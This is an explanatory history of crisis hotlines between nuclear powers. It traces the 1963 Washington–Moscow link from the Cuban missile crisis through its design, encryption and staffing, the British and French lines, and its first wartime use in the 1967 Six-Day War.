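# Crisis hotlines between nuclear powers: what they did and did not achieve

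## What a crisis hotline is and what it is meant to prevent

A crisis hotline is a dedicated communication link that two governments or their militaries keep ready for emergencies. The best known, officially called the Direct Communications Link, runs between Washington and Moscow. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to it in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. Other nuclear-armed rivals have since set up links, among them India and Pakistan, and the United States and China. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to create another for warnings about serious AI incidents.

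The 1963 hotline used teletype machines, which print out typed messages. The American end was in the Pentagon, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* (2013). The popular image of a red telephone in the Oval Office comes from films, television and campaign advertisements.

The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* defines a hotline as a link between heads of state. Governments also use the word for lines between foreign ministries, defense chiefs, navies and air operations centers.

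### A war that neither side wants

The 1963 link was meant mainly to prevent a nuclear war that began by accident, because one side misread the other, or because an explanation arrived too late. A deliberate attack seemed unlikely because the consequences would be so devastating. In December 1962, American diplomats submitted a working paper to disarmament talks titled "Reduction of the Risk of War Through Accident, Miscalculation, or Failure of Communication." Miller (2020) explains the paper's reasoning in *Nuclear Hotlines*. Governments easily see provocation where nobody meant any, or take an accident for a deliberate act, and in a crisis such a mistake can bring a fast and disproportionate response. This is called inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows more severe through accident, misreading or loss of control, when neither side intended it.

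An equipment failure or a natural event can be enough to raise fears of a nuclear attack. In *To the Point of Failure*, Walker and Wehsener (2022) describe how, in 1961, a communications link failed between NORAD, the North American air defense command, and the headquarters of the US Strategic Air Command. Strategic Air Command lost contact with three missile early-warning systems, and its officers had to wonder whether an attack had begun. In 1967, solar flares knocked out US Air Force warning radars, and officers suspected that the Soviet Union had disabled them ahead of a first strike. According to *Call me, maybe*, an investigation of hotlines for the philanthropic organization Founders Pledge, nuclear bombers were preparing to take off when solar forecasters got word to a commander that the sun was responsible.

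Moscow had done nothing in either case. A quick question over a direct line might have helped, though only up to a point, since an attacker would also have replied that nothing was going on. (Scholars call a message that costs the sender nothing, and that a liar could send as easily as an honest party, cheap talk.)

The case for hotlines depends on both sides wanting to avoid war. President Kennedy made that assumption explicit in June 1963, when he spoke of the superpowers' "mutually deep interest" in avoiding it. If one government has decided to attack, the danger does not come from a lack of information that a message could supply. The hotline may even help the attacker because, as Miller points out, a dishonest government could use it to feed its rival false information.

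Few crises fall entirely on one side of this distinction. Two governments may both fear a nuclear war and still want to win the dispute that could cause one, and each may try to frighten the other into giving way. A government that sends a threat over a hotline is then both putting pressure on the other side and giving it accurate information about where the danger lies.

Strategists thought the line could also help limit or end a war if prevention failed. Thomas Schelling, the economist and nuclear strategist who did most to promote the idea, argued that a war stays limited only if both sides understand the limits, and that enemies find it very hard to agree on limits once they are fighting. Ending a war also takes communication. This use remains untested because no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war.

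Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, which reproduces a State Department history, quotes the American suggestion that the two governments reserve the hotline for a military crisis that directly threatened one of them and moved too fast for normal consultation. The Americans feared that other uses would weaken its effect, but they chose not to list the qualifying situations in advance.

### Four kinds of channel

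Hotlines differ in who speaks and what they speak about, and four kinds matter for the record since 1963.

Leader-to-leader links connect heads of government, and the Direct Communications Link is the model for them. It exists for the gravest emergencies, and leaders rarely use it. It is fast because it bypasses most of the bureaucracy on both sides, but this also means, as Miller notes, that much of the government and military may not know what the two leaders are telling each other.

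Notification centers handle routine messages between officials, often in a fixed format, that tell the other side of an event such as a missile test or an accident. The main example is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (NRRCs), permanently staffed offices in Washington and Moscow that the two governments agreed to create in 1987. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, describe them as an always-open, secure channel for messages under arms control agreements. One such agreement requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice of a long-range ballistic missile launch, including the planned date, launch area and impact area, so that a test is not mistaken for an attack. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) argues that this danger is growing because more countries and private companies now launch missiles and space rockets.

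A deconfliction line is a link between military commands, used to keep forces operating near each other from clashing by accident. American and Russian officers had one during the war in Syria, where both countries flew combat missions in the same airspace. Miller cites press reports that the two air operations centers used it as often as ten or twelve times a day. The officers at either end can move an aircraft or delay a strike themselves, so they can handle a near miss without involving their presidents.

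The fourth kind is a contact point between technical agencies, whose staff can interpret an event that a diplomat or a general might not understand. These are fewer and more recent than the other kinds. In June 2016, for example, American and Chinese officials agreed to set up a hotline for cybercrime and related issues by that September.

The categories overlap. In 1971 Washington and Moscow agreed that the leaders' hotline could also carry notices of missile launches and other military activities that might be misunderstood. Today the American risk reduction center handles cyber incidents as well as missile launches, according to Gamberini (2024), in *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*. Miller's distinction between managing a crisis and preventing one is therefore a better guide to what a channel does than its name. A leader-to-leader link is for a crisis that already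 exists, while the lower-level channels mostly clear up incidents before they become crises.

All of these channels can also serve as confidence-building measures, which are steps, usually voluntary, that make a rival's actions easier to read without limiting its weapons. Schelling thought that merely setting up the 1963 link had some of this effect, because each side showed the other that it took the danger of unintended war seriously. Walker and Wehsener add the more practical benefit of habit. Officials who exchange routine messages every week know whom to contact, and how, when something goes wrong. A leaders' hotline that goes unused for years cannot build this habit.

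### What has to happen for a message to work

For a hotline to do any good, someone has to decide to send a message and the equipment has to carry it. The receiving side must then authenticate it, translate it and deliver it to a person with authority, who must believe it and answer. A failure at any of these steps makes the line useless.

The decision to send a hotline message is easy to overlook because it involves no technology. Walker and Wehsener observe that a government may have no procedure for alerting the person authorized to make the call, or that person may fear political damage from being seen talking to an adversary. They recommend settling in advance which incidents warrant a message, who decides to send it and who writes it.

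Transmission can fail through neglect, bad weather, jamming or sabotage. One party can also cut the connection on purpose. In 2020 North Korea blew up the liaison office it shared with South Korea as part of an effort to sever communications.

Authentication is proof that a message comes from the person or office it claims to come from. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), the two superpowers authenticated messages with encoding machines and paper tapes that held the keys. Each government prepared the tapes needed to read its own messages and gave them to the other's embassy in its own capital. A message that decoded properly must have come from someone with the matching tape. This is good evidence of which office sent the message, but it cannot show who in that office dictated it.

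Voice and video calls are more exposed to impersonation. The Russian pranksters Vovan and Lexus have spoken with several leaders, including Boris Johnson and Emmanuel Macron, by pretending to be other leaders, and AI-generated voices and faces make this easier. *Securing the Signal* (Steins, 2025), a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes that crisis devices check the sender's biometrics as well as the sender's codes. Steins rates voiceprints, the obvious choice for a telephone line, as medium in security and high in risk of misuse, while iris and retinal scans rate high in security and low in risk of misuse.

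Under the 1963 hotline memorandum, Washington writes in English and Moscow in Russian, so each side controls its own wording and the recipient's staff translate. The Arms Control Association cites translation as a reason for choosing text over speech. Leaders speaking by telephone would have depended on rapid interpretation, whereas a printed message gave them time to read carefully before replying. The link's designers wanted to reduce delay while preserving some of that time.

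Delivery means getting the message to someone who can act on it, and the memorandum obliges each government to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. This can be difficult, and a working line is little help if it reaches the wrong person. On September 11, 2001, President Vladimir Putin, worried by the raised alert level of American nuclear forces, tried to speak to President George W. Bush, but the White House could not reach Bush aboard Air Force One. The same day, NORAD asked three times for someone from the civil aviation authority to join an emergency conference call. A representative joined after about a quarter of an hour but, according to the account that Walker and Wehsener quote, knew nothing about emergency procedures and could not contact anyone who did.

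Belief cannot be engineered in the same way. Steins traces a deadly clash in Syria to a failure of belief. In Steins's account, Russia had begun to use the deconfliction line for ambiguous threats, and each side came to doubt the other's sincerity. Russia then warned the Americans to leave a position ahead of an attack, and they replied that they were staying. The reply passed through every earlier step without trouble, but Russia misread the Americans' intent and attacked anyway, with dozens of Russian casualties.

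The last requirement is that someone answers the call, and the obstacle is often political. After an American call to China's military went unanswered in February 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that the two governments disagree about what a hotline is for. The Chinese system works through slow consultation among political leaders and does not allow rival generals to talk in real time. Chinese leaders also suspect that Americans want the line so they can talk their way out of the consequences of a provocation.

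Communication in crises since 1963 has failed at different points. Sometimes the line worked but nobody sent a message, sometimes a message arrived and alarmed its reader, and sometimes nobody picked up. These failures need different remedies, and better equipment would help with only some of them.

### How to tell whether a hotline made a difference

Four questions help determine what a hotline contributed to a crisis: whether it was available, whether anyone used it, what the messages contained, and whether any evidence shows that they changed a decision.

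The easiest thing to establish is usually whether a hotline was available. Operators on both sides test the Washington–Moscow link every hour, according to Smithsonian Magazine, and breakdowns leave evidence. It is harder to establish when the link was used, because neither government has ever published an official list of the times it used it. The content of the messages is harder still. Historians have all the messages from the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, but for several later crises they rely on what presidents and their advisers chose to recall, and such accounts tend to present their tellers as firm or wise.

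The answers to these three questions do not settle the fourth. Leaders may have left a hotline unused because they neglected it or because they were already talking through their ambassadors. A threatening message may have made a crisis worse, or it may have stopped the other side from continuing on a mistaken course. A friendly exchange before a peaceful ending proves little if both governments had already decided to back down.

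When a feared war does not happen, it is hard to credit the hotline, because nobody can know what the same leaders would have done without it. Comparing pairs of countries with and without hotlines does not solve this problem. As *Call me, maybe* points out, better relations can lead two governments both to set up a hotline and to settle their disputes peacefully, even if the hotline itself has no effect. The spread of hotlines does not prove that they work either, since governments may want one for prestige or as an easy way to look responsible.

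The long peace is only weak evidence that a hotline greatly reduces the risk of inadvertent nuclear war. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 1 percent a year without a hotline and half that with one. If such wars break out at random at a constant yearly rate *r*, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−*rT*). Over sixty years that is about 55 percent without the hotline and 74 percent with it. Peace is more likely than war in both cases, and observing it multiplies the odds that the hotline halved the risk, rather than having no effect, by only about 1.35.

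Researchers can make progress by studying the steps that lead to war instead of the war itself. In *Analyzing and reducing the risks of inadvertent nuclear war*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) modeled how American or Russian leaders might mistake a false alarm for an attack. They drew on the record of near misses and used fault trees, which break a disaster down into the smaller failures that would have to combine to produce it. Such a model can estimate how much a hotline would reduce the risk of inadvertent war if it made these mistakes less likely, but it cannot show that a hotline does make them less likely, because the analyst has to supply the size of that effect.

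The best evidence that a hotline message affected a decision in a single crisis is a document from the time, such as minutes in which advisers discuss an incoming message and then drop a plan, or an order that a commander withdrew after reading such a message. Even then, the same words sent through an embassy might have worked just as well. That is less likely if the decision had to be made within minutes, the situation the hotline's designers had in mind.

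## The Cuban missile crisis and the 1963 Moscow–Washington link

### The idea before October 1962

When the Soviet Union shipped missiles to Cuba in 1962, the idea of a direct line between Washington and Moscow was at least four years old. Thomas Schelling proposed one in 1958, according to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (Koop 2012), a history of the link and its equipment. In an essay that year, "The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack," Schelling imagined a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Even if the burglar only wants to leave and the householder only wants him gone, either may shoot because he fears that the other is about to, and knows that the other has the same fear about him. Two nuclear powers that could each gain by striking first are in a similar position, and a false alarm may be enough to lead one of them to attack.

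Peter Bryant's 1958 novel *Red Alert* also featured a direct telephone line. Stanley Kubrick later adapted the novel into the film *Dr. Strangelove*.

The most persistent campaigner was Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade*, a Sunday magazine insert in American newspapers. On March 20, 1960, Gorkin published an open letter asking President Eisenhower and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to set up a direct telephone line to prevent an accidental war. It ended with the question "Must a world be lost for want of a telephone call?" He then pressed the idea on both of that year's presidential candidates, Kennedy and Nixon. Gorkin's model was the "red telephone" system that Strategic Air Command kept for its own emergencies, according to *The origins of the Cold War term "hot line"* from This Day in Quotes. That system may be one reason people picture the hotline as a red phone.

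Neither government publicly objected to the idea, and by the summer of 1962 each had proposed something like it, but as part of a package the other would not accept. Atomic Archive sets out the sequence. A conference of experts on surprise attack in Geneva in 1958 ended without conclusive results. In September 1961 Kennedy proposed measures against accidental war to the United Nations, including observation posts at air bases and transport hubs, and further inspection. An American draft treaty of April 1962 added "rapid and reliable communications" among heads of government. In July the Soviet Union included better communications between leaders in its own draft treaty, along with a ban on joint maneuvers by the forces of two or more states, which would have stopped NATO's exercises. Moscow would not separate any of this from its program for general and complete disarmament.

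There was also resistance inside the American government. Koop writes that the military and the State Department reportedly disliked the idea of a president talking to the Russians without their knowledge. Officials had an obvious interest in staying involved, but they also had a reasonable argument that a president who bypassed diplomats and intelligence staff might miss something they knew. Until October 1962, nobody had a strong enough reason to overrule them.

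### How messages traveled during the crisis

From October 23 to October 28, 1962, at least one letter passed between Kennedy and Khrushchev every day. Khrushchev's first reply to Kennedy's speech announcing the discovery of the missiles took the usual route. The Soviet government gave the letter to the American embassy in Moscow, which sent the text to Washington as a telegram (*Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, 1962). Staff had to translate, encode, transmit, decode and deliver each message, which took hours, according to ScienceNordic's *Red, white, and hot telephones*.

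The best-documented delay is that of Khrushchev's long letter of October 26, which first offered a way out. The State Department's copy, reproduced as *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), records when the letter reached the embassy, when the embassy dated its telegram and when the text reached the White House. Moscow was then seven hours ahead of Washington. In Washington time, the exchange that ended the crisis ran as follows.

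| Washington time | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 26, 9:43 a.m. | A messenger brings Khrushchev's letter to the American embassy in Moscow |
| October 26, noon | Time on the embassy's telegram with the English translation |
| October 26, 9:15 p.m. | The State Department passes the text to the White House |
| October 27, about 11 a.m. | A second, tougher letter from Khrushchev reaches Washington |
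| October 27, 8:05 p.m. | Time on the telegram with Kennedy's reply to the first letter |
| October 28, morning | Khrushchev announces over Radio Moscow that he will withdraw the missiles |
| October 28, 4:35 p.m. | The White House releases Kennedy's answer to the broadcast |
| October 28, 5:03 p.m. | Time on the telegram with the same answer |

The letter of October 26 reached the White House eleven and a half hours after it was delivered to the embassy in Moscow. Translating and preparing it there took at most a little over two of those hours. The other nine were spent encoding, sending and decoding about 3,000 words and carrying them across Washington.

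The second letter demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey, and it arrived before Kennedy had answered the earlier one. The time for the second letter comes from Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline*.

By then both leaders had begun to use faster and more public routes. *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26* (1962) shows that the administration sent the same text three ways. It cabled the embassy in Moscow, with instructions to find the highest available Soviet official, handed a copy to the Soviet embassy in Washington, and gave the text to the press. It was after three in the morning in Moscow. The next day, Khrushchev's acceptance was broadcast on the radio, while the Soviet news agency TASS distributed the official English text, *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962). In the *Department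 of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962), Kennedy wrote that he was replying "at once to your broadcast message," though the official text had not yet reached him. The press had his answer 28 minutes before the time on the telegram to Moscow.

Broadcasting was quick, but allies, generals and political opponents heard each message at the same time as its intended recipient. A leader therefore could not use the radio to try out an idea or make a concession that he wanted to keep private.

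### How far the delay added to the danger

Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, on October 27 that time was running out. According to *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry*, Kennedy warned that taking time to find a way out was very risky, that some American generals were "itching for a fight," and that events might get out of control. This is good evidence that people close to the president thought delay was dangerous, or at least wanted Moscow to think so. Kennedy was pressing for a quick answer, so he had reason to make the danger sound as great as possible. He was also talking about the time needed to reach a settlement, and sending cables took up only part of that time.

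The times in the table show roughly how much of the delay came from the channel. Some 34 hours passed between the arrival of Khrushchev's first letter at the embassy and Kennedy's reply. The channel accounted for about a third of that. Kennedy and his advisers spent the rest reading, arguing and drafting, then starting again when the second letter came in. A perfect communications link would have shortened only the delay from the channel.

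Still, the eleven-hour delay mattered, because with instant delivery Kennedy would have had the conciliatory letter for about 25 hours before the tougher one arrived, instead of about 14, and might have answered it first. As it was, the White House had two contradictory letters and, as Miller puts it, had to base decisions on speculation about Moscow's intentions. Neither side could have quickly asked the other to explain a ship's movement or a stray aircraft, the sort of problem the hotline's designers worried about most.

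The confusion was also useful. Kennedy answered the first letter and ignored the second, and Khrushchev accepted. If the two men had been in direct contact all day, Khrushchev could have asked what had happened to his demand about Turkey. Miller argues more generally that speed and clarity can be unwelcome when a government needs some ambiguity to back down.

Slow communication did not cause the crisis. Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev on October 25, in the *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1962), that he had plainly warned in early September against sending offensive weapons to Cuba, and that explicit Soviet assurances had followed. Those assurances were false, and a hotline would only have delivered them sooner. On this evidence, the danger came mostly from what the two governments had decided to do, although slow communication made the confrontation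 harder to end and left it exposed to accidents for longer.

### From working paper to working line

In his message of October 28, Khrushchev also said he wanted to continue discussing disarmament and the relaxation of tensions, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exchange. On December 12 the United States submitted its working paper on accidental war to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, a negotiating forum in Geneva to which the superpowers and sixteen other countries were invited. The paper proposed several measures, including communications links between capitals. The important change from earlier American proposals was that governments could adopt the measures together or one at a time.

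Moscow took almost four months to reply. It accepted the link on April 5, 1963, which Washington had not expected. Miller takes this from the memoir of Mason Willrich, an official at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency who drafted the American delegation's instructions. Willrich attributed Moscow's acceptance to the effect of the missile crisis. Later that month Kennedy wrote to thank Gorkin for his campaign. Charles Stelle for the United States and Semyon Tsarapkin for the Soviet Union signed the memorandum in Geneva on June 20, and it took effect the same day.

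Washington and Moscow had never before concluded an arms control agreement with only each other, and the hotline agreement of 1963 came after years in which they had agreed on almost nothing. Both wanted it because the missile crisis of October 1962 had shocked them. Its terms help to explain why they managed to agree on this measure and not on the many others that looked just as desirable after the crisis.

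The hotline limited no weapons, so neither military had to give anything up. Inspectors had been part of the American proposals since 1961, but the hotline needed none because each side could check the other's compliance by sending a test message. It was cheap, and either government could abandon it without leaving itself weaker than before. The memorandum did not oblige anyone to use the line or set a strict procedure for using it. Taylor and Bean (2022), in *Close Calls*, think these omissions were probably a compromise, arising from a worry that having and using a hotline might weaken deterrence. Using the line to explain itself quickly could make a government look less ready to fight.

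The same features limit what one can conclude from the agreement, because two hostile governments can sign something like this without trusting each other or settling any of their disputes. The *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow* (1963) called the link "a limited but practical step forward" and expressed hope that larger measures would follow.

On July 13 four American teleprinters for the link left for Moscow on the plane taking Averell Harriman to negotiate a nuclear test ban. The Soviet machines reached Washington on August 20. Technicians declared the link in working order on August 26, according to *Moscow-Washington hot line up and running* (Real Time 1960s, 1963), and it went into service on August 30.

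### How the line worked

The annex to the memorandum, in the copy kept by the Aerospace Corporation, specifies two circuits. One carried messages by cable from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. Its first leg was TAT-1, the first transatlantic telephone cable, and in London it passed through a telephone exchange in tunnels dug during the Second World War. The other circuit was a radio link through Tangier, Morocco. Operators used it to coordinate their work, and it had to be able to take over the messages immediately if the cable failed. Both circuits could carry traffic in both directions at once and stayed open around the clock.

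Moscow paid to rent the cable from Moscow to Helsinki, Washington paid for the cable from Washington to London, and the two governments split the rent for the stretch between London and Helsinki.

The link needed a backup because its cable crossed several countries and ordinary digging could damage it. A Danish bulldozer operator once cut it near Copenhagen, and a Finnish farmer plowed it up. Satellite circuits, and later fax and e-mail, eventually replaced the original system.

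Each government gave four teleprinters to the other, with a year's supply of spare parts. Because each side wrote in its own language, the Pentagon needed machines that could print Cyrillic, and Moscow needed ones that could print the Latin alphabet. The American machines were a standard model from the Teletype Corporation, while the Soviet ones came from a factory in East Germany.

A 1963 New York Times report, quoted in Dead Presidents Daily (2007), describes how a message from Kennedy to Khrushchev would travel. The White House would send the text to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. An operator there would type it, producing a printed page and a punched paper tape. After checking the page against the original, the operators would feed the tape into a transmitter, and a scrambling device would encode the message as it went out. In Moscow, another device would decode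 it and a teleprinter would print it.

The link's teleprinters handled about 66 words a minute, so Khrushchev's letter of October 26 would have taken some 45 minutes to print in Washington. If American translators had then needed as long as the embassy did to put it into English, Kennedy would have had the text in about three hours.

#### Encryption without giving away secrets

The line ran through four other countries, so its messages needed strong encryption, and both ends had to use compatible equipment. But if either government installed its best cipher machine in the other's capital, the other's experts could take it apart.

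The link used the ETCRRM II, a cipher machine with nothing secret in it, which Standard Telefon og Kabelfabrik in Oslo made and sold commercially for about $1,000. It used a method called one-time tape. A teleprinter represents each character as five electrical pulses, each either on (1) or off (0). The cipher machine compares these five digits, position by position, with five more from a randomly punched tape, and sends a 0 where they match and a 1 where they differ.

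Suppose the character is 10110 and the next five digits on the tape are 01101. The machine sends 11011. The receiving machine has an identical tape, so it compares 11011 with 01101 in the same way and gets 10110 back. If *p* is the plain text, *k* the key on the tape, *c* the coded text and ⊕ the comparison, then *c* = *p* ⊕ *k* and *p* = *c* ⊕ *k*.

An eavesdropper who picks up 11011 learns nothing about the character it encrypts. Any of the 32 possible groups of five binary digits could have produced it, given the right stretch of tape, and if the tape is random, every stretch is equally likely. This holds for a message of any length, but only if the tape is truly random, secret and at least as long as the message, and nobody uses any part of it twice, which is why operators destroyed each tape afterwards.

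The link's secrecy therefore depended entirely on the tapes, which revealed nothing about how either country protected its other communications. The National Security Agency, the American code-making and code-breaking agency, supplied the tapes for Washington's messages. Under the memorandum, each government was to hand its tapes to the other's embassy, but Koop and Crypto Museum describe each country sending them to its own embassy in the other capital, so practice may have departed from the text. Either way, the hotline could not run for long without regular deliveries of tapes through embassies and couriers.

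#### Staffing and tests

Military personnel ran the Pentagon end. Koop describes six teams of two, working eight-hour shifts, each led by an officer who served as presidential translator. They normally reported to the command center's duty commander, but when a real message arrived they locked the doors and answered directly to the president. The White House had no terminal until after the first wartime messages in 1967.

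Civilians staffed the Moscow end. Soviet sources said in 1963 that the terminal was in the Kremlin near Khrushchev's office, with arrangements to send him copies of messages wherever he was. Leonid Brezhnev, who replaced Khrushchev in 1964, later told American reporters that it was across Red Square in the Communist Party headquarters.

Washington sent the hourly test messages in even hours and Moscow sent them in odd hours. The first American test was the typist's sentence about the quick brown fox and the lazy dog, followed by the ten digits, which together check nearly every key. The Soviets sent a poetic description of the sun setting over Moscow. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that over the years the Pentagon sent the rules of golf and an essay on chili, and received an encyclopedia's account of seventeenth-century Russian hairstyles. Unfamiliar subjects were useful because they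 tested the translators as well as the equipment. The tests could not cover what happened outside the terminal rooms, where a president or premier had to read a message and decide how to respond.

#### Why the line carried text

Text gave leaders time to think, and it was also easier than speech to encrypt securely. The Norwegian machine used an unbreakable cipher and anyone could buy it, so neither government had to share secret technology. In the early 1960s engineers could hardly encrypt speech well enough for conversations between heads of government. Better methods appeared in the 1970s, but they were national secrets, and using them on the link would have meant sharing them with the other side.

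A written message also leaves both sides with a record of the same words, so they can later dispute what a sentence meant but not whether it was said.

### Objections at the time

The Republican Party attacked the hotline in its 1964 election platform. It accused the Kennedy administration of seeking accommodation with Communism without adequate safeguards, and of alienating allies by opening a hotline "first with a sworn enemy rather than with a proven friend." It compared this approach to the one that began at Munich in 1938, when Britain and France gave way to Hitler.

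When it announced the agreement in June 1963, the Kennedy administration argued that because events now moved so fast, governments needed quick and dependable communications in an emergency. It said the link would help reduce the risk of war by accident or miscalculation. The line had to run to Moscow because Washington was worried about an accidental nuclear war with the Soviet Union, not with Britain or France.

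The complaint that allies had to wait behind the enemy was wrong about at least one of them, Britain. In December 1963 a member of the British parliament asked whether the line would be extended to Downing Street. The prime minister replied that he already had "effective direct communications with President Johnson," according to Hansard (1963), the official record of debates. But allies did have some cause for annoyance. *Pipped by France over hot line to Moscow* (Bellamy, 1997), which draws on British archives, reports that the British had suggested joining the Washington–Moscow link and the Americans had turned them down.

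The charge of inadequate safeguards is harder to assess because the platform did not specify what safeguards were needed. The memorandum required little of the United States beyond keeping its end of the line working and delivering messages promptly. The Soviets could have used the link to deceive the United States, but they had already done so over Cuba before the link existed.

### Paris and London

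Other governments soon wanted lines of their own. In February 1966 the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, raised the idea with the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, as they drove to Moscow airport. In Bellamy's account, little of the Foreign Office argument that followed was about nuclear war. Officials were not sure what Wilson wanted the line for. One wrote that an emergency line might fail because "machinery that is practically never used tends to break down when it is." A line for ordinary business would duplicate the ambassadors' work.

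British officials also faced the problems that the Americans and Soviets had solved three years earlier. A British cipher machine in the Kremlin would be valuable to Soviet experts. The equipment would cost £20,000 to £40,000, and round-the-clock cover would require three Russian linguists of interpreter standard, whom the Foreign Office said it could not spare. In June the department nevertheless recommended asking the Russians again, partly to stop President Charles de Gaulle of France from getting a line first.

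France agreed to a direct link with Moscow before Britain did. On June 29, 1966, the Guardian reported that France and the Soviet Union would set up a teleprinter link between the Élysée Palace and the Kremlin, which they had agreed on during de Gaulle's state visit to Moscow. A Downing Street official described it as a simple political decision.

France and Britain both had nuclear weapons, so their lines to Moscow could be justified on the same grounds as Washington's. But neither was likely to face Moscow alone in a nuclear crisis, and the British papers contain more about de Gaulle than about accidents. The papers fit Egilsson's argument in *The Origins, Use and Development of Hot Line Diplomacy* (2006) that governments came to value hotlines more for prestige than for their use in a crisis.

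The foreign secretary told parliament that Soviet experts visited London in the summer of 1967 to discuss the equipment for a British line (Hansard, 1967). On August 25 the two governments signed an agreement, effective that day, to link the prime minister's residence and the Kremlin (UK Parliament treaty record, 1967). London and Moscow agreed in 1987 to improve the existing link (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1987), though Bellamy, writing before the 1967 papers were open, supposed that Britain had to rely on the ordinary telephone until that year.

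## The first wartime use, June 1967

The Moscow–Washington link carried nothing of substance for almost four years, until June 5, 1967, the first day of the Six-Day War, which Israel fought against Egypt, Jordan and Syria. By the end of the war on June 10, Washington and Moscow had exchanged 20 messages over the link, according to the Office of the Historian's *217. Editorial Note*, in the State Department's series *Foreign Relations of the United States*. Nineteen were between the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, and President Lyndon Johnson. The other repeated a message that the American secretary of state had already sent by telegram.

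### How the superpowers became involved

The Soviet Union armed Egypt and Syria, and Israel looked to the United States for support. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) traces the crisis to May 12, when Moscow falsely told Egypt that Israeli troops were massing on the Syrian border. Egypt then expelled UN peacekeepers from the Sinai Peninsula and closed the Straits of Tiran, Israel's outlet to the Red Sea. On June 5 Israel attacked, and within hours it had put much of Egypt's air force out of action.

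Historians still disagree about whether Soviet leaders wanted a war. Once war began, the danger was that one superpower would step in to rescue a losing ally and the other would respond. A Soviet official at the United Nations told an American diplomat that he thought the situation was more dangerous than the Cuban missile crisis, because people neither government fully controlled could draw both into the fighting.

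Neither government used the hotline during the three weeks before the war. Kosygin and Johnson exchanged letters through ordinary channels on May 27 and 28, and Moscow did not answer Johnson's. Simon and Simon count the hotline's disuse in this period as a failure, because it might have helped. But it fits the original American idea of saving the hotline for events that moved too fast for normal consultation, since there was still time for letters in late May. The Soviets were unwilling to negotiate, and the hotline could not change that.

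### The messages and how long they took

The table lists all 20 messages, with times given in Washington time. Most times come from notes typed on the messages. Those for the morning of June 6 are approximate, converted from Moscow times in Simon and Simon.

| Date | Sender | Sent | Arrived | Johnson read or approved it | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 5 | Kosygin | 7:47 a.m. | 7:59 a.m. | read 8:15 | Great powers must stop the fighting |
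| June 5 | White House | 8:15 a.m. | 8:33 a.m. | – | Repeat of the secretary of state's message |
| June 5 | Johnson | 8:57 a.m. | 8:59 a.m. | approved 8:47 | Agrees, and points to the UN |
| June 6 | Kosygin | about 5:35 a.m. | – | – | Ceasefire and withdrawal |
| June 6 | Johnson | – | about 10:45 a.m. | approved 10:02 | UN delay, Soviet press charges |
| June 6 | Kosygin | 6:07 p.m. | 6:10 p.m. | read 6:15 | The UN resolution |
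| June 6 | Johnson | 8:23 p.m. | 8:28 p.m. | approved 7:45 | Confirms the ceasefire resolution |
| June 7 | Kosygin | 8:18 a.m. | 8:23 a.m. | read 8:34 | Measures to enforce the ceasefire |
| June 7 | Johnson | 11:18 a.m. | 11:25 a.m. | approved 11:00 | Ceasefire, false charges against the US |
| June 8 | Kosygin | 9:48 a.m. | 10:15 a.m. | read 10:31 | Israel must withdraw |
| June 8 | Johnson | 11:17 a.m. | 11:24 a.m. | approved 11:00 | The attack on the USS Liberty |
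| June 8 | Johnson | 12:01 p.m. | 12:05 p.m. | approved 11:35 | Who has accepted the ceasefire |
| June 8 | Kosygin | 12:20 p.m. | 12:23 p.m. | read 12:30 | Liberty message passed to Egypt |
| June 8 | Johnson | – | – | – | A further message |
| June 10 | Kosygin | 8:48 a.m. | 8:52 a.m. | read 9:05 | Warning of Soviet action |
| June 10 | Johnson | 9:39 a.m. | – | approved 9:30 | Israeli assurances of a ceasefire |
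| June 10 | Kosygin | 9:44 a.m. | 9:52 a.m. | read 10:05 | Israel is still attacking |
| June 10 | Johnson | 10:58 a.m. | – | approved 10:50 | Asks Moscow to press Syria |
| June 10 | Kosygin | 11:31 a.m. | 11:34 a.m. | read 11:43 | Moscow has contacted Damascus |
| June 10 | Johnson | 11:58 a.m. | 11:59 a.m. | approved 11:54 | The fighting is ending |

For the messages with complete time records, Johnson had Kosygin's words in English 8 to 43 minutes after Moscow began sending them. Khrushchev's long letter in October 1962 had taken eleven and a half hours.

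Translators first made a sight translation of the Russian, usually within a few minutes, then typed a rough version and later produced an official one. The official translation could take more than two hours, and on June 5 and June 8 Johnson's reply went out before the official translation was ready.

Drafting usually took longer than transmission. After receiving a message from Kosygin, Johnson took between 15 minutes and about five hours to reply. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser whom Johnson had called back for the crisis, remembered the sessions as "pretty frenetic, with drafts, redrafts, and more redrafts." Although text allowed time to think, Kosygin's side answered one of Johnson's messages on June 10 five minutes after the Americans sent it.

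### The opening pledge

At 7:57 a.m. on June 5, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara telephoned Johnson to say that the Moscow hotline was operating and that Kosygin was apparently at the other end. When Johnson asked what the Soviets would want to do next, McNamara answered, "I don't know." The transcript is in Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, which reprints the State Department documents.

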